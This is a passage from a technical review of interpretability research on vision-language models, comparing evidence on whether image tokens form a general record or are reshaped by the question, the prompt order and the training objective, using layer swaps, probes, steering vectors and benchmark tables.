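where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of products between token vectors, scaled to sum to one. Rotating every token vector in the same way leaves the eigenvalues and the entropy exactly as they were, so the tokens could change a great deal without affecting the measure.

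Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested whether the later processing affects the answer. At one layer, they replaced the model's image tokens with the same picture's tokens from an earlier layer, let the remaining layers run, and compared the result with the model's normal answer. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned images, the similarity in meaning between the two captions stayed close to 1.0 however far apart the two layers were. Short answers to questions also changed little. When they replaced the text tokens in the same way, the answers grew steadily worse as the gap between the layers increased.

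This result has two limitations. First, the text tokens have already drawn on normally processed image tokens in the layers before the swap. If the swap comes late in the network, the text tokens may already contain most of the information needed, so the older image tokens can do little harm. Swaps in the early and middle layers are therefore a harder test. Second, the measure for captions is coarse, because two captions can have nearly the same meaning even if one omits the knife's position.

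Removing image tokens had a much larger effect than replacing them. When Ghosh and colleagues deleted all the image tokens after a chosen layer, multiple-choice answers stayed fairly accurate, but captions got much worse unless the tokens remained until late in the network. Asking for written reasoning before an answer made the model more sensitive to the deletion. The model seems to need continued access to the image tokens even where processing them further helps little, as one would expect if they act as a record that it reads from while writing.

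The results in *LatentLens* suggest that image tokens may settle early because they enter the language model in a form that words reach only after several layers, and so need little further processing. The paper compares each image token with text-token vectors that the same language model produced from about three million captions. It then uses GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five closest words fits the picture. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers studied, 68 percent of image tokens had a fitting word. Even when they had just entered the language model, image tokens were most similar to text vectors from its middle layers, roughly 8 to 16.

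None of this shows that the image tokens stay the same when the question changes. Ghosh and colleagues used the same images with captioning prompts and with questions, but they don't state whether the image or the text came first. The models they tested usually take the image first. If the image came first here, the causal mask prevented the question from affecting the image tokens at any layer, so the tokens' stability is no evidence of how they would respond to a goal that could affect them. *LatentLens* also describes its input with the image first.

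To test goal-dependence, the swapping test would have to put the question before the image and also move image tokens between runs with different questions. Ghosh and colleagues took both sets of image tokens from a single run with one question, so even if the question had come first, any effect it had on the early tokens would have carried over with the swap.

### Which layers' image tokens affect the answer

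If the image tokens carry a general record through many layers, a model could use that record at different depths for different tasks. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this with pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the word printed on a blank background or the position of an object. While the model answered a question about one image, they replaced that image's stored tokens at a single layer with the other image's. If the answer changed, the tokens at that layer must have affected it.

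In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers, the most influential layer depended on the task:

- For recognising whether an object was present, the early layers (0 to 10) had the most influence, though nearly all layers had some.
- For counting objects, the effect peaked around layer 12, where the swap changed 87.4 percent of answers.
- For locating an object, it peaked at layer 18, where the swap moved the predicted box to the object's position in the other image every time.
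- For reading printed text, it peaked at layer 22, where the swap changed 92.8 percent of answers.

The test for locating objects was the strictest, since the answer had to match the other image. For counting and reading, any change in the answer was enough, so some of these changes could be errors caused by inconsistent input. The exact layers are also uncertain, because the paper's results section gives layer 12 for counting, while its introduction gives layers 14 to 16. The order of the tasks is better supported, because Shi and colleagues found it in several models of different sizes and generations.

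They also tested standard benchmarks by dropping all the image tokens from a chosen layer onward. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when its last layers had no image tokens:

| Benchmark | None dropped | Last 4 layers | Last 8 | Last 12 | Last 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 82.8 | 74.1 | 15.3 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 20.5 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
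| CV-Bench (spatial questions) | 80.8 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 69.1 | 44.2 |
| SEED (general questions about images) | 77.6 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 52.4 |
| ScienceQA (science questions with pictures) | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 77.3 |

These results agree well with the swapping experiment. Accuracy on text and charts collapses when the cut grows from the last 4 layers to the last 8, which removes layer 22. Accuracy on spatial questions drops only when the cut also removes layer 18. On the kitchen shelf, a question about the brand on the oil bottle would probably need image tokens at later layers than a question about whether there is a bottle.

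A high score after dropping image tokens can also mean that a task needs little visual information. In CV-Bench, accuracy on counting and depth questions fell almost to chance as the tokens were dropped earlier, but accuracy on distance and spatial relations did not. Shi and colleagues attribute this to language patterns that let the model guess the answers to the distance and spatial questions. Many ScienceQA questions may also be answerable from the text, so the flat row in the table is weak evidence that the model had already taken what it needed from the image early on.

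Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, kept the image tokens in place. For each layer, they averaged the results of its learned transformations over the image tokens of 100 examples, then ran the model with these averages substituted for the real results. Each image token keeps its existing vector, but the layer adds the same generic update to every patch. The text tokens also receive only an average from the image at that layer, because the keys and values are among the replaced results.

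Chowdhury and colleagues patched more and more layers, starting once from the input and once from the output, and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing the normal image processing in many early and late layers reduced accuracy only a little, but replacing it in the layers between them reduced it much more. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, these sensitive layers were roughly 14 to 21. Replacing the text tokens' results hurt accuracy at most depths. They propose that the middle layers transfer the relevant visual information into the text tokens, and that the late layers then produce the answer mostly from those tokens. The patching alone can't confirm this, because it stops the image tokens from updating and also stops the text tokens from drawing on them, and either could cause the loss.

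How much processing the model could skip depended on the task. When the researchers allowed a 3 percent loss of accuracy on a validation set, they cut the computation of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by about 55 percent on one test of spatial relations but by only about 17 percent on TextVQA, which fits the finding that reading text depends on late layers. The choice of layers was not always reliable, since it was based on 100 validation examples. When they allowed a 5 percent loss, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the full TextVQA test fell from 77.3 to 18.2 percent.

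The two studies seem to conflict on object recognition. Shi and colleagues found that early layers influenced it most, while Chowdhury and colleagues could patch several early layers with little loss on a test of whether objects are present. The studies used different models and different interventions. Swapping in a blank canvas gives the model false information, which can change the answer even if other layers hold the correct information. Patching with averages removes the information at the patched layers, but the model can still get it from later ones. A layer can therefore influence the answer when swapped even if patching shows that the model can do without it.

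These studies refine the idea of one record that a goal uses late. In an image-first VLM, the image tokens at each layer are the same whatever the user asks, but the tokens that matter most to the answer may be at layer 18 for one question and layer 22 for another. The goal would then affect which layer's version of the record the model uses, as well as which part of the picture. To answer whether the shelf holds a knife, the model may draw on the image in the first ten layers without altering any image token, so "late" can't simply mean "in the last layers".

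The evidence that the question itself determines the layer is still indirect. Shi and colleagues used different images for different tasks, such as printed words for reading and geometric shapes for counting, so the kind of image might explain part of the difference. Ghosh and colleagues used the same images for both tasks when they removed image tokens, and captioning still depended on the tokens at later layers than multiple-choice answering did. But they scored captions by similarity in meaning and multiple-choice answers by exact match, so the size of that difference is hard to judge. A cleaner test would be to ask two questions about the same photograph, such as what the label on a tin says and where the tin stands, and swap the image tokens one layer at a time for each question.

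## The view that goals change the visual representation itself

Much of the evidence for a general record comes from prompts that put the image first, so the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the image tokens. Song and colleagues put the text first in two open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and found that the image tokens change with the question. On their account, the question adds a mark to the tokens of the object it is about, and later layers strengthen the attributes that matter for the answer, such as that object's colour.

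The idea comes from research on biological vision, where an animal's goal can direct its attention to a place or a feature and so alter how its brain represents a stimulus. On this view, typing "List the hazards" before the photograph of the kitchen shelf would change a VLM's vectors for the knife as well as how later text tokens use them.

### Finding the marked object with a probe

Each of the three objects in the synthetic images has one of six colours and one of six shapes, and no two in an image share either. Every object fills a block of four by four image tokens, so the researchers know exactly which tokens belong to it. They asked three kinds of question and labelled the object that each question is about as the referent:

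| Task | Example question | Referent | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any intervention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | "How many shapes are red in the image?" | Any red shape | 94 |
| Yes/no | "Is there a circle shape in the image?" | Any circle | 89 |
| Spatial | "What shapes are above the green square?" | The one shape above the square | 99 |

For each task and layer, they joined an object's sixteen token vectors and trained a linear probe on 1,000 images to predict whether the object was the referent. The counting and yes/no tasks gave the same pattern as the spatial task described earlier, including chance accuracy in every layer with the three control texts.

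The controls show that the labels don't leak through the images, as they would if more questions were about hearts than crosses. The true list also shows that naming every object is not enough to produce the mark.

The controls don't rule out the possibility that naming one object is enough. In the counting and yes/no tasks, the question contains the referent's own colour or shape, so the tokens of a red heart might reflect only a match with the word "red". The experiment has no control text, such as "Red is a warm colour", to test this. The spatial task largely avoids the problem because its question names the green square and neither of the other two shapes, so the probe can succeed only if the network has identified which of them is above the square. But a statement about "the shape above the green square" would refer to the same object without asking for anything. The probe shows that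 the network marks the object a text refers to, but the text may not need to be a request.

The paper's results section and the caption of its spatial plot put the mark's peak in the middle to late layers, but the conclusion places the mark in "early to mid layers". The first account fits the other experiments better. Accuracy is near chance in the early layers, the steering starts no earlier than the middle layers, and the paper explains the later attribute changes by proposing that the middle layers identify the object. The conclusion may refer to where accuracy begins to rise.

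### Steering with the mark

To test whether the mark affects answers, Song and colleagues used the steering vector described earlier, built from pairs of prompts such as "What shape is left of the blue square?" and the same question with "right". If $h_l(o,p)$ is the activity at layer $l$ for the tokens of object $o$ under prompt $p$, the vector is

$$v_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_l(o_i,p_i^{+})-h_l(o_i,p_i^{-})\right]$$

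where $p_i^{+}$ makes the object the referent and $p_i^{-}$ does not. The object is the same in both runs, so whatever its tokens carry regardless of the question cancels in the subtraction. Averaging over many objects then removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them. The researchers scaled the result to length 1 and added or subtracted a multiple of it at the tokens of a chosen object.

They also varied the prompts with negations, such as "How many circle shapes?" against "How many not circle shapes?" In InternVL3-8B, these pairs made the vectors for counting and yes/no questions work poorly, so there they used only pairs without negation. How well a vector works therefore depends partly on how it is built.

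The test covered 1,000 examples that the model answered correctly before the intervention, and each task had its own measure of success:

- **Counting:** subtracting the vector from the only green shape should change the answer from 1 to 0, and adding it to a shape of another colour should change it from 1 to 2.
- **Yes/no:** subtracting it from the only circle should turn "yes" into "no", and adding it to some other shape when there is no circle should turn "no" into "yes".
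- **Spatial:** adding it to the wrong shape and subtracting it from the right one should make the model name the wrong shape.

Counting had the lowest success rate, about 60 percent. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that not every task relies entirely on the mark. Their limit on steering strength may also have lowered the rate.

Vectors from one task usually worked on the others. For example, a vector made from yes/no questions could change a count. This suggests that all three tasks use nearly the same mark, although the spatial vector transferred poorly to counting.

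The vectors also worked on photographs, although they came entirely from coloured shapes. The test used 100 images from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Each image had at most four objects, all of different kinds, with three clearly separated from left to right. In one example, the prompt asked for all the objects to the left of a bottle, and moving the mark from the correct object to another changed the answer to "wine glass". An answer counted as a success only if it named the new object and left out the original one. Vectors from a different task did less well on photographs than vectors from the same task, but far better than random ones.

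The selection excluded cluttered scenes, so the photographs were unusually tidy. A row of identical cups on a shelf, or a knife half hidden behind a tin, would be a harder test of whether the mark stays attached to one object.

### How a question strengthens attributes

The second kind of recoding concerns what the tokens represent about the object. To measure it, Song and colleagues first built a concept vector for each colour and shape. They ran 1,000 images with no text in front, averaged the token vectors of all objects with attribute $a$, and subtracted the average over all objects:

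$$V_l^{a}=\frac{\mu_l^{a}-\mu_l}{\lVert\mu_l^{a}-\mu_l\rVert}$$

They then measured how strongly an object's tokens represent the attribute under a given prompt by projecting them onto that vector:

$$\text{Proj}_l(o,a,p)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}h_{l,j}(o,p)\cdot V_{l,j}^{a}$$

Here $j$ indexes the object's sixteen tokens, each with its own part of the concept vector. If the projection of a red heart onto "red" rises when the prompt changes, the heart's tokens have moved closer to the network's ordinary representation of red things.

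The simplest experiment compared the prompts "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" and "Focus on the color of each object in the image" with the true list of objects. Over 5,000 images, the shape prompt raised the average projection onto each object's own shape and had little effect on its colour, and the colour prompt did the reverse. This is better evidence for a goal than the counting and yes/no probes provide. The shape prompt doesn't contain the word "heart", though the list does, so the tokens of a heart can't have moved towards "heart" by copying the word from the prompt.

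When the researchers compared the two instructions directly, the shape prompt also lowered the projections onto shapes that were absent from the image. They call this active suppression, but the way they built the concept vectors may be enough to explain it. Every object has exactly one shape, so if $f_a$ is the share of objects with shape $a$, then

$$\sum_a f_a\,(\mu_l^{a}-\mu_l)=0$$

The projections onto the six shape vectors therefore cannot all increase at once. If an object's tokens move towards "heart", they must move away from at least one other shape, even without a separate mechanism to suppress it.

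Another experiment did not use concept vectors. It used 36 images of single objects, one for each combination of colour and shape, and two questions, "What is the shape of this object?" and "What is the color of this object?" For each layer and question, the researchers measured the similarity between every pair of images and checked how well shared shape or shared colour explained the pattern. Shape explained it better under both questions, but its advantage shrank under the colour question. The goal therefore changed how similar the images were to one another, which is the kind of change that CKA can detect.

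The front/back test checks whether selecting an object strengthens attributes that the prompt doesn't mention. Each image shows two large overlapping shapes, and the model has to describe either the one in front or the one behind. Because the shapes overlap, the researchers measured projections over all the image tokens. Prompting the model to describe a shape raised the projections onto that shape's colour and form, whether it was in front or behind. Projections onto absent colours and shapes stayed near zero, whereas a general increase in activity would have raised those too.

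In the last test, which returned to spatial questions, Song and colleagues kept the image fixed and compared "What objects are left of the blue square?" with the same question about the right. In the late layers, an object's tokens projected more strongly onto its own colour and shape when the question referred to that object. This effect began several layers after the probe could first identify the referent, so they suggest that middle layers select the object and later layers sharpen its attributes.

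The order of the two stages is plausible, but the measurements could account for part of the delay between them. A probe can pick up a weak signal because it learns whichever direction best separates referents from other objects. The projections use directions fixed in advance from runs without text, so they may miss the change until it is large. One could test the order directly by adding the mark to an object nobody asked about and checking whether the representation of its colour grows stronger a few layers later.

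### Testing whether the stronger attributes affect the answer

Song and colleagues first tested the effect on answers with the freezing experiment described earlier, in which they measured the model's confidence as the gap between its scores for two possible answers:

$$\text{Gap}=z(\text{referent's colour})-z(\text{other object's colour})$$

where $z$ is the score for a word as the next piece of the answer. The gap shrank less when the freeze began later, and the same happened with shape.

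They interpret this as evidence that the strengthened attributes contribute to the answer. But freezing stops all later processing of those tokens, and it also gives later layers vectors in the format of an earlier layer. Either effect could reduce the gap even if the attributes had never grown stronger. The interpretation would have been more convincing if freezing the same object had reduced the gap less when the question was about something else.

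The result is compatible with the swaps by Ghosh and colleagues, in which older image tokens hardly changed the model's short answers, because a model can become less confident in "red" and still answer "red". Freezing would be stronger evidence against the general-record view if it often changed which colour the model named.

An intervention in the appendix comes closer to isolating the attributes. At layers 20, 22 and 24, the researchers added a multiple of a single concept vector to an object's tokens and left later processing to continue:

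$$h_l(o,p)\leftarrow h_l(o,p)+\alpha V_l^{a}$$

The multiple $\alpha$ ranged from −120 to 120. Strengthening the referent's attribute widened the gap, and weakening it narrowed it. The same edits to the other object moved the gap over a much smaller range. This experiment partly answers what freezing left open, because it changes one attribute without stopping any processing. The strength of "red" in the referent's tokens affects the answer at layers where the question normally increases that strength.

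The difference between the two objects is weaker evidence than Song and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the question's effect on the attributes acts specifically at the referent's tokens. But if text tokens draw more on the object they need, editing that object will matter more even in a network whose image tokens never change with the question. The test also doesn't establish that the ordinary increase is large enough to matter. Testing that would require subtracting from the referent's tokens the amount the question had added along the colour vector, then measuring how far the gap falls.

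### A change in perception or a note attached to it

Both effects count as recoding, but they have different consequences for whether a description can be trusted. Pencilling a tick next to the knife in a printed photograph of the shelf changes the print, but not how the knife looks.

The mark on the referent resembles that tick. One vector works for red hearts, blue crosses and wine glasses, so it can carry very little information about how any of them looks. Song and colleagues rightly treat its success across tasks and image types as evidence of a general mechanism, but that success is also a reason to doubt that the vector changes what the network represents about the object's appearance. On this reading, the image tokens could hold a general record of the image, with added marks that leave the record itself unchanged, which is close to the view that goals act late.

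Stronger attributes are harder to describe as a note, because they change how much of the vector represents colour and how much represents shape. Still, the reported changes strengthen attributes that the object already has. None of these experiments turned red into blue, and in the test with single objects, shape remained easy to detect when the question was about colour. To test whether emphasizing one attribute reduces accuracy on another, a researcher could put "Focus on the shape" before the image and ask about colour after it. If the colour answers got worse, the instruction would have changed what the model can report, not only what it tends to mention.

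*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large the changes are in Qwen3-VL-8B. It compared image tokens at layer 18 with those from the same image shown alone. With a system prompt before the image and the question after it, the average cosine similarity was 0.91. The causal mask hides the question from the image tokens in that order, so the system prompt caused the whole shift, though it only told the model to be helpful, detailed and polite. Moving the question in front of the image lowered the average to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. More than half of that average shift was therefore already present with the system prompt alone.

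They also asked two questions about one photograph of a living room, "What sport is on TV?" and "What is the cat doing?" The image tokens were identical under both questions at every layer when the image came first, but their similarity fell to 0.825 by the last layer when the question came first. Even then, the two questions changed the tokens in nearly the same way, and only about 5 percent of the change depended on which question was asked. That part was spread across the picture rather than concentrated on the television or the cat.

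Part of the apparent conflict with the localised effects in the synthetic images comes from a difference in method. Song and colleagues compared questions with each other, so their subtraction removes whatever all questions have in common and leaves only the small part specific to each question. The steering results indicate that such a part can determine an answer. The spread across the picture is a more serious difference, but it comes from one photograph. Abhinandan and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-VL feeds visual features into its language model at several depths, which could blur a local effect.

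To see what the changed tokens represent, they used the logit lens, which converts a token's activity into the word the model's output layer would assign to it. When a question about whether an adult is chasing a child came before the image, patches that had been decoded as "boy" and "running" were decoded as "ahead" and "chase". They describe this as steering perception towards the question. But because the question is about chasing, the tokens might have picked up "chase" from the text without any change in how they represent the boy. The shape-and-colour experiment is stronger evidence on this point because its instructions don't contain the attributes they strengthen.

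### Adding a description before the image

The evidence so far shows that text can change image tokens, but not that the changed tokens represent the scene better. Liu and colleagues tested whether they do by measuring how well the tokens support visual tasks when the model doesn't have to write an answer.

They examined the value vectors that the language model stores for each image token in three VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To test segmentation (finding the patches that belong to an object or class), they passed the name of the class through the language model and selected the patches whose value vectors best matched the result. To match the same part of an object in two photographs, they looked for the most similar value vectors. They scored the value vectors from every layer and attention head and reported the best result.

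The prefix experiment used LLaVA-OneVision 7B, with different texts placed before the image. For finding an object from a phrase, the true prefix was a caption. For matching parts, it was the object's name, and for road scenes, it was a sentence stating the time of day and the type of road. The random prefix was always the sentence about croissants and tea.

| Prefix | Object from a phrase | Matching parts | City street by day | Highway at night |
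|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| True | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Random | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| False | not tested | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

Only the night-time gain exceeds one point. Calling the night-time scene a city street in daytime lowered the score by 1.3 points. LLaVA-OneVision has 28 layers with four sets of values each, so its best score is chosen from 112 candidates, and small differences could partly result from that selection.

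The results with false prefixes make the pattern more credible. In all three tests that included a false prefix, it scored lower than the irrelevant sentence, which we would expect if the image tokens incorporate the text's description of the picture. A user who writes "Here is my tidy, safe kitchen" before the photograph of the kitchen shelf may therefore make the image tokens slightly less useful for finding the knife.

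It is less certain that the true sentence improves the visual content itself. The night-time test scores patches by how well they match a class name, so the score could rise because the tokens became easier to match with words. Matching parts between photographs only requires comparing image tokens with each other, and the gain there was 0.4 points.

### Whether recoding improves the answers

If goals improved the visual representation, one might expect VLMs to answer better when the question comes first. Most do worse. Abhinandan and colleagues tested five models on NaturalBench, where a model gets credit for a group of four image–question pairs only if it answers all four correctly. They placed the question before the image, after it, or in both positions:

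| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 | 19.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 | 36.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 | 25.3 |

The second and third rows show the models in which Song and colleagues found recoding. Both do clearly worse with the question first, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses 17.5 points. This weakness did not show up on the simple synthetic tasks, which the models answered almost perfectly even with the question first.

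Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the loss to the distance between the question and the answer. When hundreds of image tokens separate the two, the position that produces the answer attends little to the question. They tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes-or-no pairs by blocking attention from that position to one part of the prompt at a time. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and blocking the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking the question barely changed accuracy and blocking the image lowered it by 9.6 points.

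This pattern suggests that the tokens nearest the end of the prompt pass on information from earlier ones. When the question comes last, its tokens already contain information from the image, and the reverse is true when the image comes last. In question-first prompts, the answer may therefore depend on the question partly through the image tokens, which would give recoding a role in producing the answer. The evidence is limited because accuracy was only about 58 percent in both orders before any blocking, and because the image tokens also contain the visual information that the answer needs anyway.

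The column for prompts with the question both before and after the image offers a better test of whether recoding helps. Under the causal mask, the second copy of the question cannot affect the image tokens, so they are the same as in the question-first prompt. The second copy also restores easy access to the question. If the recoded tokens were better for answering, this arrangement should beat the question-last prompt. On NaturalBench, it scores 2.7 points higher in Gemma-3-27B and 1.0 higher in InternVL3-8B, almost the same in two models, and 8.6 points lower in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

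The results are better on Winoground, a test of matching images to captions that use the same words in different orders. Adding the first copy of the question raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on this test from 31.8 to 37.5 percent, but lowered its score on open questions about photographs from 83.4 to 82.1. Some of these differences may come from repeating the question, or from a prompt format that was rare in training. Abhinandan and colleagues call the effect on perception benign, which fits the results for most of their models but seems inconsistent with those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

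Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found the same disadvantage in three models and three other benchmarks. On MMStar, a set of questions that require the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.1 percent with the image first and 45.3 percent with the question first. To find where the two orders diverge, they copied the final token's activity from an image-first run into the same layer of a question-first run. In InternVL2-8B, this corrected few answers when done before layer 17, but many from around layers 18 to 20.

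They conclude that the failure arises in a narrow band of middle layers. The swap shows by which layer the final token has enough information from the image-first run to produce the right answer. It doesn't show whether the question-first run failed because its image tokens had changed or because its final token used them badly, since the inserted activity bypasses both problems. Swapping the image tokens between the two orders would distinguish these explanations.

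When the image comes before the question in a prompt, the question cannot mark the image tokens or strengthen any of their attributes. Yet the models that show these effects answer harder questions better in that order. They must have another way to find the knife when someone asks about hazards, presumably by using the text tokens to select what they need from unchanged image tokens. These models therefore recode the image when the prompt allows it, but the benchmarks give little reason to think that they depend on doing so.

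## The view that training gives every layer a purpose

On a third view, even image tokens that no request can affect depend on a goal, because training set the weights that produce them. The task a network was trained on determines which differences between images its layers keep. If nothing in training depended on whether a knife's blade sticks out over a shelf, the encoder may represent that detail poorly, in which case neither "Describe this" nor "List the hazards" will recover it.

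The argument starts from how training works. At each step, the training procedure estimates how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change with every weight in the network, and moves each layer's weights $W_l$ in the direction that lowers it:

$$W_l\leftarrow W_l-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_l}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The rule is the same for the first layer as for the last, so training adjusts even an edge detector's weights according to their effect on the loss. Later layers can't restore what an earlier one removes, so a difference between images may be lost early if the objective doesn't reward keeping it. Trained networks are more likely to shrink such a difference until later layers can hardly use it than to erase it completely, which they rarely do.

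This shows that the objective acts on every layer that training updates, but not that different objectives produce different layers. If detecting edges helps with naming objects, judging distances and reading labels, all three objectives could lead to the same first layer, and that layer would not be goal-dependent. Alain and Bengio's untrained network made handwritten digits easier to classify, so some useful structure needs no objective at all. The view therefore needs evidence from networks trained on different tasks, which the comparison of nine loss functions could not provide.

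### Two tasks in one network

Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, trained two versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Both networks received the same photographs of objects, each with a three-letter label printed over it at a random size, colour and position. Both had to name the object's specific class out of 234. The networks differed only in their second task. One had to name the object's broader class and the other had to identify the printed label, each from 15 classes.

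To measure how much a unit contributes to a task, the researchers replaced its weights with random values centred on the learned ones and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class moved. For class $y$ and images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the contribution of a unit with weights $\theta$ is

$$C_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x_j)}{1-p(y\mid x_j)}-\log_2\frac{p_{\setminus\theta}(y\mid x_j)}{1-p_{\setminus\theta}(y\mid x_j)}\right|$$

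where $p$ is the intact network's probability and $p_{\setminus\theta}$ is the average over 100 random replacements. Averaging over a task's classes gives the unit's contribution to that task. A shared unit contributes about equally to both.

In layers 2 to 5, units contributed much more equally to the two related tasks than to the two unrelated ones. With unrelated tasks, sharing generally declined towards the higher layers. Scholte and colleagues had expected both networks to share the first layer almost completely, but the network that read labels shared less of it. They suggest that reading the labels needs little from that layer except horizontal and vertical lines. If so, the task affects even the layer that researchers usually consider the most general.

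The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The paper shows the sharing as a colour map, without a number for each layer, and uses one trained network for each pair of tasks. The random weights also had the same spread in every layer, so comparing the two networks at one layer is safer than comparing layers within a network. A more basic problem is that a unit's contribution depends on how later layers use its output. Two networks could develop nearly the same features in layer 2 and differ only in which of those features the later layers use for each task.

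Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) report in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* that networks also came to separate faces from objects through training alone, with nothing built in to favour the division. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. These findings make it less likely that the result with printed labels applies only to text, which looks unlike anything else in a photograph.

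### Describing a place or walking through it

Both of those studies examined what happens when two tasks share a network. In *Learning Task-Relevant Visual Features from Large Language Model Embeddings*, Greene and Hansen (2025) trained a separate network for each task. They collected descriptions of 5,582 photographs of real places from 4,903 people. Some people described the scene in general, and others described the paths someone could walk through it. A language model converted each description into a vector of 768 numbers. Greene and Hansen then trained two copies of ResNet-18, one for each kind of description, to predict these vectors from the photographs. Both copies had already been trained to recognise places.

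On new photographs, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.72 for general descriptions and 0.67 for navigation. It fell when the researchers tested either network on the other kind of description. In the last convolutional layer, the navigation network's strongest responses were lower in the image, where the ground usually is, while the general network's were in a wide band across the middle.

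The researchers then showed 60 people only the quarter of an image that had activated a network most, or the quarter that had activated it least. People had three answers to choose from, and they were right 55 percent of the time with the most active regions and 48 percent with the least active. They also did better when the regions came from the network trained for their own task, though this advantage was larger for naming the kind of place than for navigation. So the regions that most activated each network also matter to people doing the corresponding task.

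In the kitchen shelf example, the study suggests that a network trained on safety reports and one trained on captions could respond to different parts of the same photograph before anyone asks them a question. It doesn't support the claim that training gives every layer a purpose. Greene and Hansen chose the last convolutional layer because it is close to the sentence vectors, and the general-record view also predicts a difference there.

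### Objectives across 64 models

A much broader comparison has the same limitation. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) covered 64 vision models, including classifiers trained on labels, models trained to match images with text, and self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. For each pair of models $f$ and $g$, it computed CKA on each of 23 sets of images. It then tested whether pairs that resembled each other on one set also did so on another:

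$$\rho\big(s_A,s_B\big),\qquad s_A=\big(\text{CKA}(Z_A^{f},Z_A^{g})\big)_{f\neq g}$$

Here $Z_A^{f}$ is model $f$'s activity on image set $A$, and $\rho$ is the correlation across pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pattern of resemblances between models is the same on photographs of flowers as on medical images, apart from a change of scale.

Across all pairs of image sets, the average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The training objective affected the correlation more than the model's architecture or size did. Similarities were most consistent for self-supervised models and least consistent between image–text models and classifiers. The paper proposes that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features work poorly for images outside those categories.

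Models did not need similar representations to be accurate either. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA scores, so quite different ways of organising the photographs support the same task. On single-domain datasets, such as flowers, accurate models resembled each other more closely. The choice of objective may therefore matter less when a task has few workable solutions.

The objective is hard to separate from the training data in this collection. Only image–text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a classifier. The comparison also used one late layer from each model, but which layer depended on the type of model. It was usually the layer before the output for classifiers, an averaged layer for self-supervised models, and the image encoder's output for image–text models. The paper acknowledges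 that the self-supervised layer may lie further from the model's training task, which alone could make its similarities more consistent.

### A vision encoder before and after multimodal training

In many VLMs, developers continue to train the vision encoder together with the language model, so its objective changes from matching captions to helping produce answers. LLaVA-OneVision 7B began with SigLIP and trained it further in this way. Liu and colleagues compared the original SigLIP with the version inside the VLM, and with the best of the value vectors that the language model stores for the image:

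| Task | Original SigLIP | Encoder after VLM training and projection | Best values in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Finding a shared object across images | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Segmenting a named class (ImageNet-S) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Finding an object from a phrase | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Matching parts across photographs | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
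| Following an object through a video | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

The original encoder scores 2.1 to 8.0 points higher on all six tasks, so an objective that rewards only correct text may make an encoder worse at locating things. But the figures in the middle column were measured after the projection layer, so the drop in scores could arise in the encoder, the projector, or both. Measuring the fine-tuned encoder just before the projector would settle this, and probing each of its blocks would show how far back the change goes.

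The language model recovered some of the loss. Its best scores beat the original SigLIP on the last three tasks but fell short on the first three. Segmentation scores rose until layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. Matching scores improved in layers 7 to 10 and then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later layers shift to producing text, which would mean that a single objective gives different layers different jobs.

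### Training on preferred answers

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* avoids the projector problem, at least in part, because it tests encoders after detaching them from the language model. In this paper, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of continuing a VLM's training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a good answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses a worse answer to the same question and widens the gap between the two:

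$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c\mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c\mid I,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^r\mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r\mid I,q)}\right]\right)$$

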